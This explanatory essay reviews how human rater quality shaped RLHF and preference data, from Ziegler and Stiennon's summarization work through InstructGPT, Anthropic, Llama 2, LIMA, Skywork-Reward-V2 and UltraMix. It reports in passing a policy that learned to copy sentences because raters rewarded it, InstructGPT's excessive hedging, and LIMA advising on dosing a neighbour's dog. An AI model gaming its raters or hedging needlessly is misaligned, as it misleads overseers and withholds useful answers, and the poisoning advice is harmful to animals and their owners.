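The researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and when the researchers checked 60 of the model's summaries, 55 were accurate, compared with 27 of 60 from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were taking a shortcut, since they could work quickly by mainly checking for copying. They described a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and the quality that raters were judging.

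A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported much closer agreement between raters and researchers. The last column below corrects for chance, assuming that a guesser picks each option equally often.

| Project | Who was compared | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
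| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two raters | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | A researcher and a rater | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A researcher and a rater | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |

In the 2019 figures, the raters' disagreement with the researchers about summaries looks systematic, as one would expect if raters rewarded copying and researchers didn't. If the raters had shared the researchers' standard and only made more mistakes, corrected agreement between the two groups would be about $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.28}$, or 0.37, which corresponds to raw agreement of 52%. Actual raw agreement was 38%, with a margin of about five points. For another task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, the same calculation gives 47% and actual agreement was 44%, so random error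 could explain the disagreement there.

The 2019 paper gives agreement between researchers and raters on summaries as 46% in its main text but 38% in its appendix table. The main text probably repeats the figure for agreement between two raters by mistake. If 46% is correct, the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance.

Bad labels were also hard to catch because OpenAI used labels for training almost as soon as they arrived, while the model was still changing. Scale hid test questions among the real ones and dropped freelancers who did badly on them, but by then some of their labels had already reached the reward model.

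Stiennon and colleagues slowed down the collection of comparisons by sending them out in large batches and retraining the models between batches, which left time for checking. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. They kept the job only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. They also paid by the hour, so raters earned nothing extra by rushing.

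Offering two options instead of four probably explains little of the rise in agreement. After correction for chance, the researchers agreed with one another about equally in both projects, which suggests that the two tasks were about equally hard. The 77% figure, however, comes from a favorable subset, comparisons between summaries by a single small model. The estimate for the whole training set is 73%, or 0.46 after correction for chance, which is still far above 0.17.

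It is harder to say how much the new process improved the summaries. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. This was much lower than the 96% for the copying model, although the researchers had more confidence in the new model. The new project used stricter raters and excluded very short and very long human summaries, so the two scores measure different things. Also, if raters reward the wrong quality, a policy trained on their labels will learn that quality and score well with them.

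The newer project also used larger models, a tighter length limit, cleaner Reddit data and a different arrangement of the networks in PPO. It started from models already trained to imitate human summaries, which alone could account for much of the drop in copying. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same starting point with their original raters, and whole-sentence copying on Reddit fell from 71% to 6%. On 80% of posts, those raters preferred the model that copied more. A better starting policy can evidently reduce copying even when raters would reward it.

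Better credentials probably don't explain the closer agreement. Scale AI supplied raters to both projects, though the second also used Upwork and another vendor, and neither project required subject expertise. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey in the second project, about 28% had a master's degree or doctorate. Removing raters with low agreement afterward did not improve the reward model either, so the gains seem to have come from teaching raters the task. In Coyne's terms, this is clearly extension, because the researchers used their own judgment to define a good summary.

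### Screened contractors and select crowdworkers

OpenAI kept much of this process for InstructGPT and added a screening test. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, the test mainly measured whether applicants agreed with the developers on which content was sensitive and which answers were better. About 90% of the contractors had an undergraduate or master's degree, so some would have counted as experts under Wu and Aji's loose definition. But OpenAI did not match them to prompts by subject, and generally told them to skip any prompt they lacked the expertise to judge.

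As a check, Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters without screening them. These raters ranked the finished models in a similar order to the screened raters and strongly preferred every InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 baselines, so InstructGPT didn't only please the people who had trained it. The result doesn't show whether screening improved the model, because nobody trained a model on the unscreened group's labels.

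Anthropic chose raters differently for HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers guessed people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They invited US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification and checked samples of their writing. They did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give the same return as a smaller, more strictly checked dataset.

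When Anthropic's researchers reviewed their crowdworkers, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. OpenAI had used twice as many contractors to label data for InstructGPT. Anthropic's researchers kept the best writers on a list of "select" workers, invited them to a chat channel and later hired more people through Upwork. They had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers and found the quality considerably lower, though they based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Both companies therefore selected their raters, OpenAI partly for agreement with its researchers and Anthropic for lively writing.

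Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. They called this poor but suspected that the sample was unusually difficult. The closest match is the 77% from the summarization project, though judging an open-ended conversation may be harder than judging a summary of a Reddit post. InstructGPT's 72.6% isn't comparable because it measures how often raters agreed with each other.

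Low agreement harmed the reward model less than one might expect. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, though it was trained only on the crowdworkers' labels. This should happen if much of the disagreement is random error.

Other errors were probably systematic. The researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and noticed that the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. One test item, written by people, compared an admission of ignorance about American presidential elections with a fluent explanation that contained subtle mistakes, including a claim that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes (the real number is 270). The reward model scored the explanation much higher. The researchers point out that the model had been trained only on machine-written answers, so the item may have been too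 unfamiliar to be a fair test of the raters.

InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it said there was no way to predict the result and then listed possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. If they were right, the instructions visibly affected the model's behavior, regardless of how much the raters knew about the subject.

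The two models differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of using screened contractors instead of lightly vetted crowdworkers. InstructGPT's largest version had 175 billion parameters, and Anthropic's had 52 billion. OpenAI's reward models had 6 billion parameters, while Anthropic's went up to 52 billion. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning on written answers, which Anthropic skipped, and Anthropic trained for harmlessness, which OpenAI did not do separately. OpenAI's prompts came mostly from its customers, while Anthropic's came from the crowdworkers' own conversations. Anthropic also updated the models in its labeling interface about once a week during the last phase, so its raters compared better answers as the project went on.

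Each company also mostly used its own raters to judge its models. OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its model to conversations written by professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers advised treating this result with caution. The two percentages come from different raters and different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the models, let alone the people who labelled data for them.

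OpenAI disclosed much less afterward. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information on how the company hired or prepared raters for GPT-4 and its successors.

### Meta's vendors

Meta made the most direct claim about vendors. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of openly released models, states that different platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". The report gives only one sentence to this comparison, which is the one outsiders would most like to see.

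Meta's account of vendor-written data concerns supervised fine-tuning, not preference labels. Meta began with public datasets but found that many lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. It set aside millions of third-party examples and had vendors' workers write new ones. Results "notably improved" with the first several thousand, and Meta stopped at 27,540. The researchers compared their experience with LIMA, a model tuned on a small, carefully chosen set of examples.

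In the section describing this, Meta names no vendor and gives no score for the model before or after the switch. It also doesn't report how many vendors it compared, how far apart their models were, or whether any vendor used specialists. Without the size of the difference, readers can't tell whether changing vendors mattered as much as, for example, doubling the data or starting from a better base model.

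The reason for the difference is just as unclear. In Meta's examples, the same person wrote the prompt and the answer, so one vendor's data could have produced a better model because its prompts were more varied and difficult, even if its answers were no better than a competitor's. Vendors may also have differed in how they trained their workers and checked their work. The evidence supports Meta's modest conclusion that buyers should check data even when it comes from a vendor.

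Meta's researchers compared answers written by people with answers from the fine-tuned model on 180 examples and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. They decided to shift effort from having people write answers to having them compare answers. Once a model writes about as well as a vendor's workers, a developer gains little by paying them to write more training examples, but they may still be able to tell which of two answers is better.

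Meta then collected more than 1.4 million preference pairs. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta gave raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each.

Meta was much less strict about other people's preference labels than about their written answers. It kept the public preference datasets in its training mix because they did no measurable harm and it thought they might make the reward models more robust. It trained the safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which crowdworkers had labelled. Meta therefore found a use for crowd labels when the task was comparison, although its experience with supervised data is often read as a case for quality over quantity. One possible reason is that a careless written answer gives the model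 a bad example to imitate, whereas a careless comparison only weakens a preference, provided that most raters get it right.

A buyer who ranked vendors by reward model accuracy would favor whichever one received the easier pairs. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with Anthropic's crowdworkers on 72.0% of helpfulness pairs but with Meta's own raters on only 63.2%. Meta's pairs came from closely related versions of one model, so many were nearly tied. The reward model agreed with Meta's raters 80.7% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. The lower overall agreement with Meta's raters is therefore not evidence that the crowdworkers were more reliable.

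### What happens during a vendor contract

Lambert describes how a developer buys preference data. This is one practitioner's account, without measurements, but it helps explain why companies learn less from their purchases than one might think.

The buyer first has to find a vendor with capacity. Good vendors have more demand than they can meet, so they favor customers who are famous or have large budgets. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The buyer and vendor then agree on a contract, which may by default forbid the buyer to release the data, and on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

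As an example, Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth around $500,000, that runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries. The buyer trains on each batch, looks for problems and asks the vendor for changes. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the labels from the early weeks, when both sides are still working out what the instructions mean. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

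But a team without a working training pipeline can't tell the vendor what to fix, and may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons between answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

This schedule makes it hard to compare vendors fairly. In a two-week trial of a new vendor, a developer compares labels from workers who are still calibrating with labels from an established vendor's workers, who have finished. Physicians could produce worse labels than experienced crowdworkers in such a trial simply because the physicians had not yet learned the guidelines.

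Comparing early and late batches from a single vendor is no easier. By the later batches, the raters have had practice, but the instructions have also changed and the answers come from a newer model. Anthropic's researchers had this problem when they tried to measure the benefit of updating their models weekly. They thought their crowdworkers had probably improved over the same period, which could have accounted for some of the gain, so they ran a separate experiment with the dataset size held fixed.

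Outsourcing can also hide who the raters are. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries and shell companies before reaching a worker. She cites SOMO, a Dutch research organization, which counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labeling, with at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some vendors employ their workers, while others, such as Scale AI's platform Outlier, pay independent contractors by the task. If a developer finds one vendor's data better than another's, the difference may come from how each vendor pays its workers.

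### Engineers in place of contractors

In 2026 Meta went beyond hiring specialists through a vendor and assigned its own staff to produce training data. NewsGhana's *Meta's New AI Unit Nears Revolt Over Forced Transfers*, which summarizes coverage by *Wired*, *Business Insider* and Reuters, reports that Meta set up a group called Applied AI in March and staffed it with roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers. Many had to accept the transfer or leave, and began calling themselves draftees. Several told *Wired* that the work was soul-crushing. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious".

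According to an internal note seen by *Business Insider*, Meta made the change because its models still could not match people at technical tasks such as writing software, and it wanted more real examples for them to learn from. In a leaked recording, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that employees would produce better training data than outside contractors. He cited the experience of Alexandr Wang, the Scale AI founder who became Meta's chief AI officer after its $14.3 billion deal with that company.

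Zuckerberg's opinion deserves some weight because he presumably had access to Meta's results with contractors and to an adviser who had built a business on contractors' work. But he was also defending an unpopular decision, and the reports mention no test in which employees' data trained a better model. The employees may well be better programmers than the contractors but still do the job badly if they resent it.

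It is also unclear how much of this work involved preference labels. Stan writes that engineers were drafted to label data, but *Wired* reports that they invented coding puzzles and problems for the models to solve. An engineer who writes a hard problem with a reliable test can improve a model without comparing two answers. That may be a better use of the engineer's knowledge, since Nvidia's reward model did poorly on code after training on software engineers' preferences.

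### What continued spending shows

Wang and colleagues' argument from continued spending on specialists is somewhat persuasive, because developers have unpublished results and strong reasons not to waste money. They train on each batch soon after it arrives, so a vendor whose data never helped should eventually lose the contract. Repeat purchases from a vendor are therefore better evidence that its data helps than its advertising is.

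However, these reports mostly show whether adding labels helped, rather than how much the raters' expertise contributed. Suppose a developer buys 20,000 labels from physicians and its next model improves on medical questions. The developer then knows that adding those labels was better than adding none. To find out what the physicians' training contributed, it would need a matched comparison with labels from people without that training, and with a release approaching it has little reason to pay for one.

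Some of the money spent on experts also pays for work other than judging answers. Lambert writes that much of the demand for human data is now for prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. A mathematician may be worth hiring to invent such problems even if her preferences between two finished proofs add little to a crowdworker's. Total spending on experts doesn't show how much goes to each use.

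Developers also still pay for cheaper work. Until April 2026, Meta had a large contract with Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers in Nairobi labeled data for Meta's AI systems, including its smart glasses. Arends reports that Sama laid off more than 1,000 people after Meta ended the contract, a decision that one worker linked to a newspaper's revelations about the glasses. She also cites a forecast that the data-labeling market will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034, but that total covers labeling of every kind. Developers probably buy expert and less specialized labor for different tasks, so their spending on either doesn't prove that expertise improves models or that they can often do without it.

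A decision to switch vendors would be more revealing, provided the buyer had given both vendors the same task and compared the resulting models. Meta must have made some comparison of this kind to write that vendors led to markedly different performance. If it published those scores, even without the vendors' names, outsiders could learn more about the value of better raters than they would from further increases in budgets.

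## What small, carefully made datasets show

Meta stopped at 27,540 written examples for Llama 2, and its researchers compared their experience with LIMA, a model tuned on only 1,000. The best-known small, carefully made datasets did not get their quality from domain experts, and their makers improved different parts of the data. Their results therefore offer at most indirect support for paying experts, who could supply a small amount of excellent data.

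### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If it holds, a few examples of the right style should be enough for tuning. They tested it by training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate 1,000 answers, without preference pairs or a reward model.

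Websites supplied 750 of the examples: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote another 200 prompts and answers themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. On Stack Exchange, they started with the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A program then removed answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. Votes were less useful on Reddit, where jokes often score highest, so the researchers picked the stories by hand.

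Crowdworkers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 new prompts, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. LIMA did at least as well as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65% of prompts. It did at least as well as the April 2023 versions of Google's Bard on 58%, Anthropic's Claude on 46% and GPT-4 on 43%. These percentages include ties, so the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts.

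The result fits the hypothesis, but the test probably measured style better than knowledge. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers gave errors little weight relative to length, and if LIMA's judges were similar, a model that had learned only a helpful tone could have done well. GPT-4, used as a second judge, gave much the same results, but it may share this weakness. On 50 shared comparisons, crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 81% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 78% of the time. These figures give half credit when only one rater calls a tie. Each has a margin of error of about 11 points, so they rule out only a large difference between the groups.

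The claim that less is more comes from further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose answers ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers led to grades about half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. It also led to higher grades than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, although the two sites differ in other ways too. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no clear difference to the grades.

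Zhou and colleagues conclude that good answers and varied prompts matter more than quantity. But the half-point gain is hard to interpret because they filtered answers by length and style as well as votes. Removing every answer under 1,200 characters trains a model to write longer answers, and a language model used as a judge may score those higher even if they are no more accurate.

Small additions helped when they covered something new. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%. But a small dataset leaves gaps. LIMA's training data had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the model responded safely to six of ten malicious prompts. When a user planned to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food, it recommended Benadryl and listed the tablet sizes.

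### Why LIMA says little about expert raters

LIMA used supervised fine-tuning on written examples, each of which carries far more information than a preference label. Its 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and the answers showed the model what to write at every step. A thousand preference labels add at most a thousand bits, one for each choice between two answers. So even if 1,000 good answers are enough to teach a style, it doesn't follow that 1,000 good comparisons are enough to train a reward model.

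LIMA also relied on careful selection rather than domain experts. Nobody checked the credentials of the people who wrote the Stack Exchange answers. The answers were filtered using votes from the site's users, a crowd with some interest in the subject. The result therefore supports choosing well among ordinary people's work at least as much as it supports hiring specialists.

Later work supports part of LIMA's claim. *ALMA* (2024) reports performance close to that of Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3, after training the base model with about 5,000 written examples and about 4,000 human-labelled judgments. But the method used these to generate much more training data, and it also trained a model to judge answers. Only the human contribution was small, and it included judgments, which LIMA did not use.

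Preference training can also produce gains that imitation did not. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, applied DPO to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Its score rose only from 62.3 to 63.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but from 72.5 to 80.4 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis would predict that pattern. Yet the model's score on competition mathematics nearly doubled, from 12.1 to 22.7. A change of format alone would not explain that gain, though the training may have brought out an ability the model already had.

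### Checking labels by hand and by machine

Preference data provides a closer test. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to work out which labels to trust. They kept 26 million pairs and used them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the researchers, checked labels by hand. Language models had written a note for each pair describing the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. The pairs they checked formed a "gold" set.

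The researchers trained a reward model on other pairs, which language models had labelled, and used the gold set to find its mistakes. They then searched the unverified data for similar pairs. If the reward model gave probability $p$ to the answer the raters had chosen, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

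Each mistake led to eight new pairs, and each correct choice made with 90% confidence led to one. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples from the gold set. The team ran eight rounds of this process.

The second stage involved no human raters. The researchers kept a pair if its original label matched the ranking of a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and also matched either the language models' label or the ranking of the best reward model from the first stage. They also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding those pairs back.

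In one of their experiments, the same raters labelled three sets of pairs, with more help for each set than the last. The researchers trained a reward model on each set combined with the same starting data.

| What the raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting data only) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the notes on each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
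| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets contained different pairs, and the researchers found beforehand that this alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points. The first gain is therefore too small to mean much, but the last is probably real. The same people rated all three sets, so their credentials can't explain that gain. Ordinary raters who look things up may provide some of what developers hope to get from experts, though practice could have contributed to the gain if the raters used the full set of tools last.

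The tools included language models, but when those models filtered the data alone, the score rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. The difference grew over the eight rounds. Filtering with a reward model and language models but no human guidance reached 74.2, while the version with human guidance reached 79.0. Adding the reversed pairs raised the score with human guidance to 83.0 but barely changed the score without it.

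More data helped only after this checking. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to an early version of the dataset gave almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.3 on six benchmarks. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million checked pairs, averaged 86.1 on the same benchmarks. LIMA's scores had stopped improving with more filtered answers, but the reward models' scores kept rising with more checked pairs, perhaps because each preference label carries so little information.

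The reward model trained on checked data also produced a better policy. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a tuned Llama 3.1 model, whose average score on four benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9 with the new reward model but fell to 31.6 with the company's earlier one of the same size. The new reward model also had far more training data, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from better labels and how much from more labels. Good data also don't guarantee a good reward model. With the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored 6.5 points lower on average than one built on Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice the gain from the full checking procedure.

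### Pairs the raters could not judge

Liu, Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs that their raters could not decide even with their tools. They write that people without domain expertise can't easily tell which answer is better in some pairs. For those, they consider language models with tools the only practical option unless a developer pays for expensive experts.

They compared several ways of relabeling the gold set. On objective questions, raters working without language models matched the original labels 81% of the time. Language models matched them 75% of the time alone and 93% of the time with human guidance and similar human-labelled examples. On subjective questions, the figures were 76%, 63% and 84%. The original raters had used tools, so the comparison favors methods that resemble theirs. If the gold labels contain a mistake that only a cardiologist would notice, a method that reproduces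 the mistake scores better than one that corrects it.

The researchers therefore show that untrained judgment can be improved cheaply, though the improvement may stop at the difficult pairs. They didn't have experts label those pairs, so the size of any remaining expert advantage is unknown. It is probably small across all 26 million pairs but large for a medical chatbot, because discarding the pairs that raters can't decide leaves fewer examples where a specialist would help most.

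### A smaller mixture of preference pairs

Djuhera and colleagues audited five public datasets without collecting new human labels. They scored the existing pairs and trained models on each dataset with the same DPO settings. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model, rated each prompt for clarity and difficulty and sorted the prompts by task. FsfairX, a reward model, scored both answers in each pair. In four of the datasets, it scored the preferred answer higher only 70% to 80% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that many labels were wrong.

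They used these scores to build a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs where the prompt was clear and not very easy and FsfairX's scores matched the label, then dropped those whose preferred answer had a low score relative to others in its dataset. This left about 170,000 pairs. They found the mixture was weak on code and following instructions, so they added about 17,000 mathematics and code pairs and then 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks.

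| Training data | Size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 44,218 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

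The final mixture, UltraMix, was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better, and it also ranked first with six other starting models. But UltraMix isn't a small dataset, and about 81% of it comes from TuluDPO. The result is best understood as evidence that removing the right third of a large dataset can improve it.

It is less clear which pairs should have been removed. For Llama, filtering by prompt and reward gave almost the same score as TuluDPO, so this first version mainly saved training time. Most of the gain came with the later additions. The last step is described as adding 3,000 pairs, but the paper's breakdown of sources implies that it also brought in about 12,000 from TuluDPO and removed nearly 9,000 from UltraFeedback. The two datasets overlap, so removing duplicates may have swapped one version of a prompt's answers for another. Either way, the last improvement can't be attributed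 to the 3,000 extra pairs alone.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested a rival filter, which keeps pairs of responses whose scores differ widely, and combined it with their own filter for prompt quality. That combination scored exactly the same as UltraMix's first version on all 14 benchmarks, for both Llama and Qwen. Either the two mixtures are the same or the table repeats a set of results, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rival method.

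### When two answers are nearly the same

HelpSteer, the only one of the five whose raters were all people, improved the Llama model by less than half a point. The audit found that its two answers usually received similar scores from FsfairX, and suggests that near-identical answers give a weak training signal. The DPO loss shows how this could happen even if every label is right. Write $m$ for the scaled difference in log-probabilities inside the loss. The gradient for one pair is then

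$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y_l|x)\big].$$

The bracket compares the changes to the policy that would make each answer more likely. If the answers are almost the same text, the two terms mostly cancel, and training on the pair changes the policy very little. A more careful rater can change which answer is $y_w$, but not how much the answers differ.

However, answers with similar scores can still differ in their text. Two quite different answers may be equally good, in which case the label records little more than a rater's taste. Or the answers may differ in one crucial fact that the reward model's scores don't reflect, as with RM-Bench's sentences about Schrödinger's cat. A correct label is useful for a pair like that, because what remains after the cancellation concerns mostly the words that matter, but a filter that removes every pair with a small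 score gap would discard the pair.

Wide gaps don't guarantee useful training either. Djuhera and colleagues also filtered HelpSteer3-Preference, the Nvidia dataset with specialist raters. Keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps lowered Llama's average by 1.1 points and Qwen's by 0.7. Some of that loss may have come from less data, but the drop also fits Gooding and Mansoor's suggestion that models learn little about closer choices from pairs with one obviously bad answer.

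HelpSteer's poor result has other possible causes. The dataset, specifically HelpSteer2, was by far the smallest of the five. The audit rated 35% of its prompts average or worse, and only about 9% of them involved mathematics or code, which several of the benchmarks test. The preference labels were also indirect, because raters had scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the researchers treated the answer with the higher mean score as the preferred one.

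That could mislabel a pair even when the raters made no mistakes. If the mean covers all five qualities, an answer with scores of 3, 4, 4, 1 and 1 averages 2.6. A less correct but wordier answer with scores of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3 averages 3.0, so it is labeled as the better one, and the policy learns to prefer it.

### A reward model as referee

The audit depends heavily on FsfairX, so its findings are only as good as that model's judgment. Suppose a share $a$ of the labels is correct, the reward model ranks a share $f$ of pairs correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on a share

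$$af + (1-a)(1-f)$$

of the pairs. If every label is right and the reward model is right 75% of the time, they agree on 75% of pairs, which is in the middle of the range that the audit found. The disagreements therefore don't show that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. When the two disagree, the label is more likely to be right whenever $a$ is larger than $f$. With 90% correct labels and an 80% accurate reward model, the label would be right in about 69% of disagreements.

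An accuracy of 75% may even be too high an estimate. In tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, FsfairX scored 84.7 on the first RewardBench but 63.1 on a test of human votes and 59.9 on JudgeBench. It would be unreliable for checking whether a specialist had labelled a difficult pair correctly.

A mediocre reward model can still make a poorly labelled dataset more accurate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used one of their company's older reward models to filter their own collection of pairs, much of which language models had labelled, and then had people check pairs from it. People agreed with the original label on 69% of the pairs the filter kept. On the pairs it removed, they agreed with the reward model 57% of the time. So the filter removed many correct labels but left a more accurate set. If the original labels had been better, more of the labels it removed would have been correct.

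Another problem is that the reward model, FsfairX, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets in the audit. TuluDPO also overlaps with UltraFeedback. FsfairX may therefore have favored labels similar to those in its training data, and filtering with it could pass that bias on to UltraMix.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 39 public datasets by training a separate reward model on each. The model trained on about 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena visitors was the best at predicting other votes from the same website, but it ranked only about thirtieth on the average of seven benchmarks. A comparison based only on Arena votes would have ranked that dataset first.

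FsfairX agreed with UltraFeedback's labels about as often as with HelpSteer's, so its familiarity with UltraFeedback did not obviously dominate the audit. But the agreement rates could also be similar if UltraFeedback had worse labels and familiarity made up the difference. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second reward model and found a similar spread of gaps, which is mildly reassuring. However, they showed this for TuluDPO and ORPO, not for HelpSteer, where the small gaps most needed checking. Two reward models can also produce similar histograms while disagreeing about which pairs are mislabelled.

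UltraMix's benchmark results are more trustworthy than the audit of individual labels, because FsfairX chose the training pairs but did not grade the finished models, and most of the 14 benchmarks have answers a program can check. But those tests do not measure whether a reply is clear or kind, so a filter could remove labels expressing those preferences without lowering the scores.

### What "quality" meant

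LIMA's quality came from its prompts and written answers, and it had no preference labels. In the Skywork experiment with notes and tools, raters worked to improve the labels, so it is the closest of these results to a test of better raters, although the raters didn't have to be specialists. UltraMix's filter selected prompts, answers and labels together, then changed the balance of tasks, so its success can't be credited to any one of these factors.

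A developer who hires a pharmacist just to label pairs improves only the labels, and the pharmacist can add little if the prompts are vague or both answers are equally good.

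## Whether models trained on expert judgments behave differently

A model's benchmark average can rise while its answers become wordier, more flattering or better at defending mistakes. A matched comparison of policies trained on expert and crowd labels could show whether expert judgments change this behavior, but nobody appears to have published one. In the closest work, on prose style, researchers built a reward model from professional writers' edits and had other writers judge the text it selected.

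### A reward model made from writers' edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) took its preference pairs from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that trained creative writers had revised, with about eight edits to each. The researchers assumed that every revision was better than its draft, so they didn't need anyone to choose between the two. LAMP also includes a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. In a paragraph about someone sitting in a car during a storm, the writer's edits included cutting a comparison between the rain and the narrator's heartbeat, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

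Editing avoids the problem of choosing between two bad answers, since the editor writes a better one. The original and edited versions also have much the same content, so they differ mostly in prose.

The reward model started as ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small network that processes text but doesn't generate it. The researchers trained it on 1,000 of the pairs to identify the revision when given both versions of a paragraph, and to predict the score of a single paragraph. Each task had 2,000 examples, because each pair appeared in both orders for the first task and supplied two scored paragraphs for the second. Since the model was trained to predict scores, its output is a predicted rating. Unlike a gap between Bradley-Terry scores, a one-point gap between these ratings doesn't correspond to a fixed probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring text.

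The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the same pairs, and for some versions they added explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best version averaged 70.2% on their benchmark, compared with 74.3% for the small model.

That benchmark combines five sets of paired texts, with a total of 4,729 judgments. The table gives the percentage each model got right. Pangram is the detector of machine-written text from the literary reader study, and Skywork-8B is a general reward model that scores 93% on RewardBench. LM Arena is the later name of Chatbot Arena.

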